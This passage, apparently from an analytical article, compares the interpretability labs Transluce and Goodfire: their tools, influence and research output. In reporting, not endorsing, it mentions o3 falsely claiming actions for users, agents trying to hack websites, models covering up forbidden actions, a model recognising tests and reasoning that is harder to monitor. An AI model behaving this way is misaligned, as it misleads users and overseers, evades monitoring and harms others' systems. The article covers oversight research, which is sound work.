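| Huang and colleagues (Transluce) | December 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B | Decoder recognized 50% of harmful requests presented as dreams |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (Anthropic) | May 2026 | Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Found cases in which Claude privately recognized a test |
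| Ai2 on Goodfire's data debugging | September 2026 | Olmo 3 | Traced harmful compliance to particular training examples |
| Tigges and colleagues (Goodfire) | November 2026 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Descriptions predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron fires |

Transluce's two papers used a model that was already more than a year old when the papers appeared. Goodfire's Qwen model has more than four times as many parameters, although it uses only about three billion per token. Cammarata reports similar results for models as large as Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model with trillions of parameters.

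But Transluce has moved beyond small models. In February 2026, Goodfire described how it collected internal activity from a trillion-parameter model. That August, Transluce published *Scaling Activation Oracles to Trillion-Parameter Models*. An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about another model's internal activity, much as the concept decoder does. Going by publication dates, Transluce was six months behind, but the comparison may be unfair to it because collecting the activity is only the first step toward training a model to explain it.

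A lab of about 20 people can work on the largest open-weight models, but it still needs an invitation to study the strongest closed ones.

### Use by others

Transluce and Goodfire have both released tools for Llama 3.1 8B. Arora and colleagues used Transluce's neuron descriptions to interpret the Dallas circuit. To compare neurons with autoencoders, though, they used Llama Scope, another public release, rather than Goodfire's autoencoders.

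Goodfire, the company, has borrowed from Transluce, the nonprofit, more clearly than the reverse. Goodfire's neuron paper continues work that includes Transluce's, and a Goodfire researcher demonstrated a repair to a single neuron on a question from Transluce's WeirdChat. Such borrowing can make Goodfire look further ahead.

Universities and other non-commercial groups also supply tools. NDIF, a service led by Northeastern University, lets researchers run experiments remotely on large open-weight models. Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration of a tool that Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* for reading a model's intermediate concepts.

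Docent is Transluce's best evidence that it keeps pace, if the measure is how widely a tool is used. Besides having well-known users, Docent is, according to Transluce, integrated with SWE-bench, a widely used test of whether AI agents can fix real software. Goodfire may have nothing as widely used by safety evaluators. But Docent analyzes transcripts rather than model internals, so its success isn't evidence that a nonprofit keeps pace in interpretability.

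### Influence on how models are built

Influence is the hardest of these to judge, because developers rarely explain why they changed a model. Before OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 in 2025, Transluce tested it and found that it persistently made up actions it claimed to have taken for users. Transluce told donors that more people saw its report on social media than saw the official release, but that publicity doesn't show that OpenAI trained the next model differently. There is better evidence of influence at Anthropic, which used Transluce's tool Docent in its own safety review before releasing Claude 4.

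Goodfire has a shorter path to influence because it works directly on training. Ai2 could have used its method to identify which examples to remove before training Olmo, and customers can already use Silico to change their own models. Ai2 praises the research but doesn't say that it has changed its dataset. The strongest sign of influence on a frontier developer is a report by The Information that Sam Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during OpenAI's talks with Goodfire.

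No frontier developer is yet publicly known to have trained a model differently because of either lab's interpretability research. Goodfire seems more likely to influence training first, since its current assignment at OpenAI includes debugging training runs.

### What Transluce works on now

Transluce sorts its research under three headings. Counting the 29 items on its research page by year gives this picture:

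| Type | 2024 (from October 23) | 2025 | 2026 (to November 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training models for oversight | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Evaluations | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Incident investigations | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| News and essays | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 9 | 16 |

Work on training models for oversight grew slightly, from four items to five, but its share of the total fell from 44% to 31%. Most of the growth in the total came from evaluations and investigations. Three of the five investigations are posts on the volunteer blog, and each probably took much less staff time than a technical paper. Without those three posts, the share for oversight training would be 38%.

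Transluce has no heading for interpretability, which obscures a larger shift away from work on model internals. It lists the circuits paper under "Training Models for Oversight," although the method's main attraction is that it requires no training. Judging by their titles, all six items under that heading from 2024 and 2025 are about what happens inside models, but in 2026 only the activation oracles work clearly is. The other 2026 items include a general plan, an essay on oversight assistants, and a study of how to get a model to produce an exact string of text.

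Steinhardt's plan for an oversight model suggests that Transluce sees work on model internals as one method among several, rather than leaving it to richer teams. He treats the model under study as a small world that a researcher can act on and measure. The researcher can change the prompt, steer the model's internal activity or retrain it, then measure the result by reading its answers or its internal activity.

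The concept decoder already applied a narrower version of this idea by learning to predict text from internal activity. The oversight model would learn to predict many kinds of results from many kinds of experiments. The technical work is therefore better described as widening than as leaving interpretability. Interpretability has become one method among several, and researchers will presumably use it only when it predicts something that methods needing fewer resources miss.

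The investigations need a different explanation. They began in September 2026, when Transluce found traces of AI agents trying to hack websites, and they involve searching public records, not training models. Transluce took on this work because the discovery was alarming and the lab was in a position to investigate. The work still leaves its researchers less time to study circuits, a tradeoff that is easier for Goodfire to make because its budget is much larger.

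### The developers' teams are changing too

Like Transluce, a Google DeepMind team has moved away from seeking a complete explanation of how models work. In December 2025, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped focusing on ambitious reverse-engineering. It would instead choose practical problems that suited its skills and measure its progress with experiments.

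Anthropic's team followed a year later, when Lindsey announced a change of priorities on December 3, 2026. He writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text is working well. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

He also gives more urgent reasons. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why. The answer often depends on what the model was "thinking", which they can't always learn from what it wrote. They also need to predict how training will affect a model's behavior.

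If the richest teams have stopped trying to explain networks completely, Transluce is unlikely to have lost ground by stopping too. Its bets on describing internal activity in words and on investigating incidents look fairly good. They also put it in more direct competition with Anthropic. Anthropic has complete records of what its own agents did, while Transluce has to work from the traces those agents leave on public websites.

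Cammarata thinks the outlook for understanding networks in detail is far better than he had feared, and Goodfire is describing neurons one by one while the developers are putting less effort into such projects. Critics of venture funding expect companies to neglect this kind of basic research, which has no obvious customer. Goodfire, though venture-backed, is doing more of it than the nonprofit for now, but may be able to afford it only while investors are enthusiastic.

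Lindsey's reasons also include a warning for labs that mostly study what models write. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As this continues, Docent users will learn less from the transcripts it searches, and tools like the concept decoder will matter more. Transluce knows how to build those tools, but it can use them only on models whose internal activity it can read.
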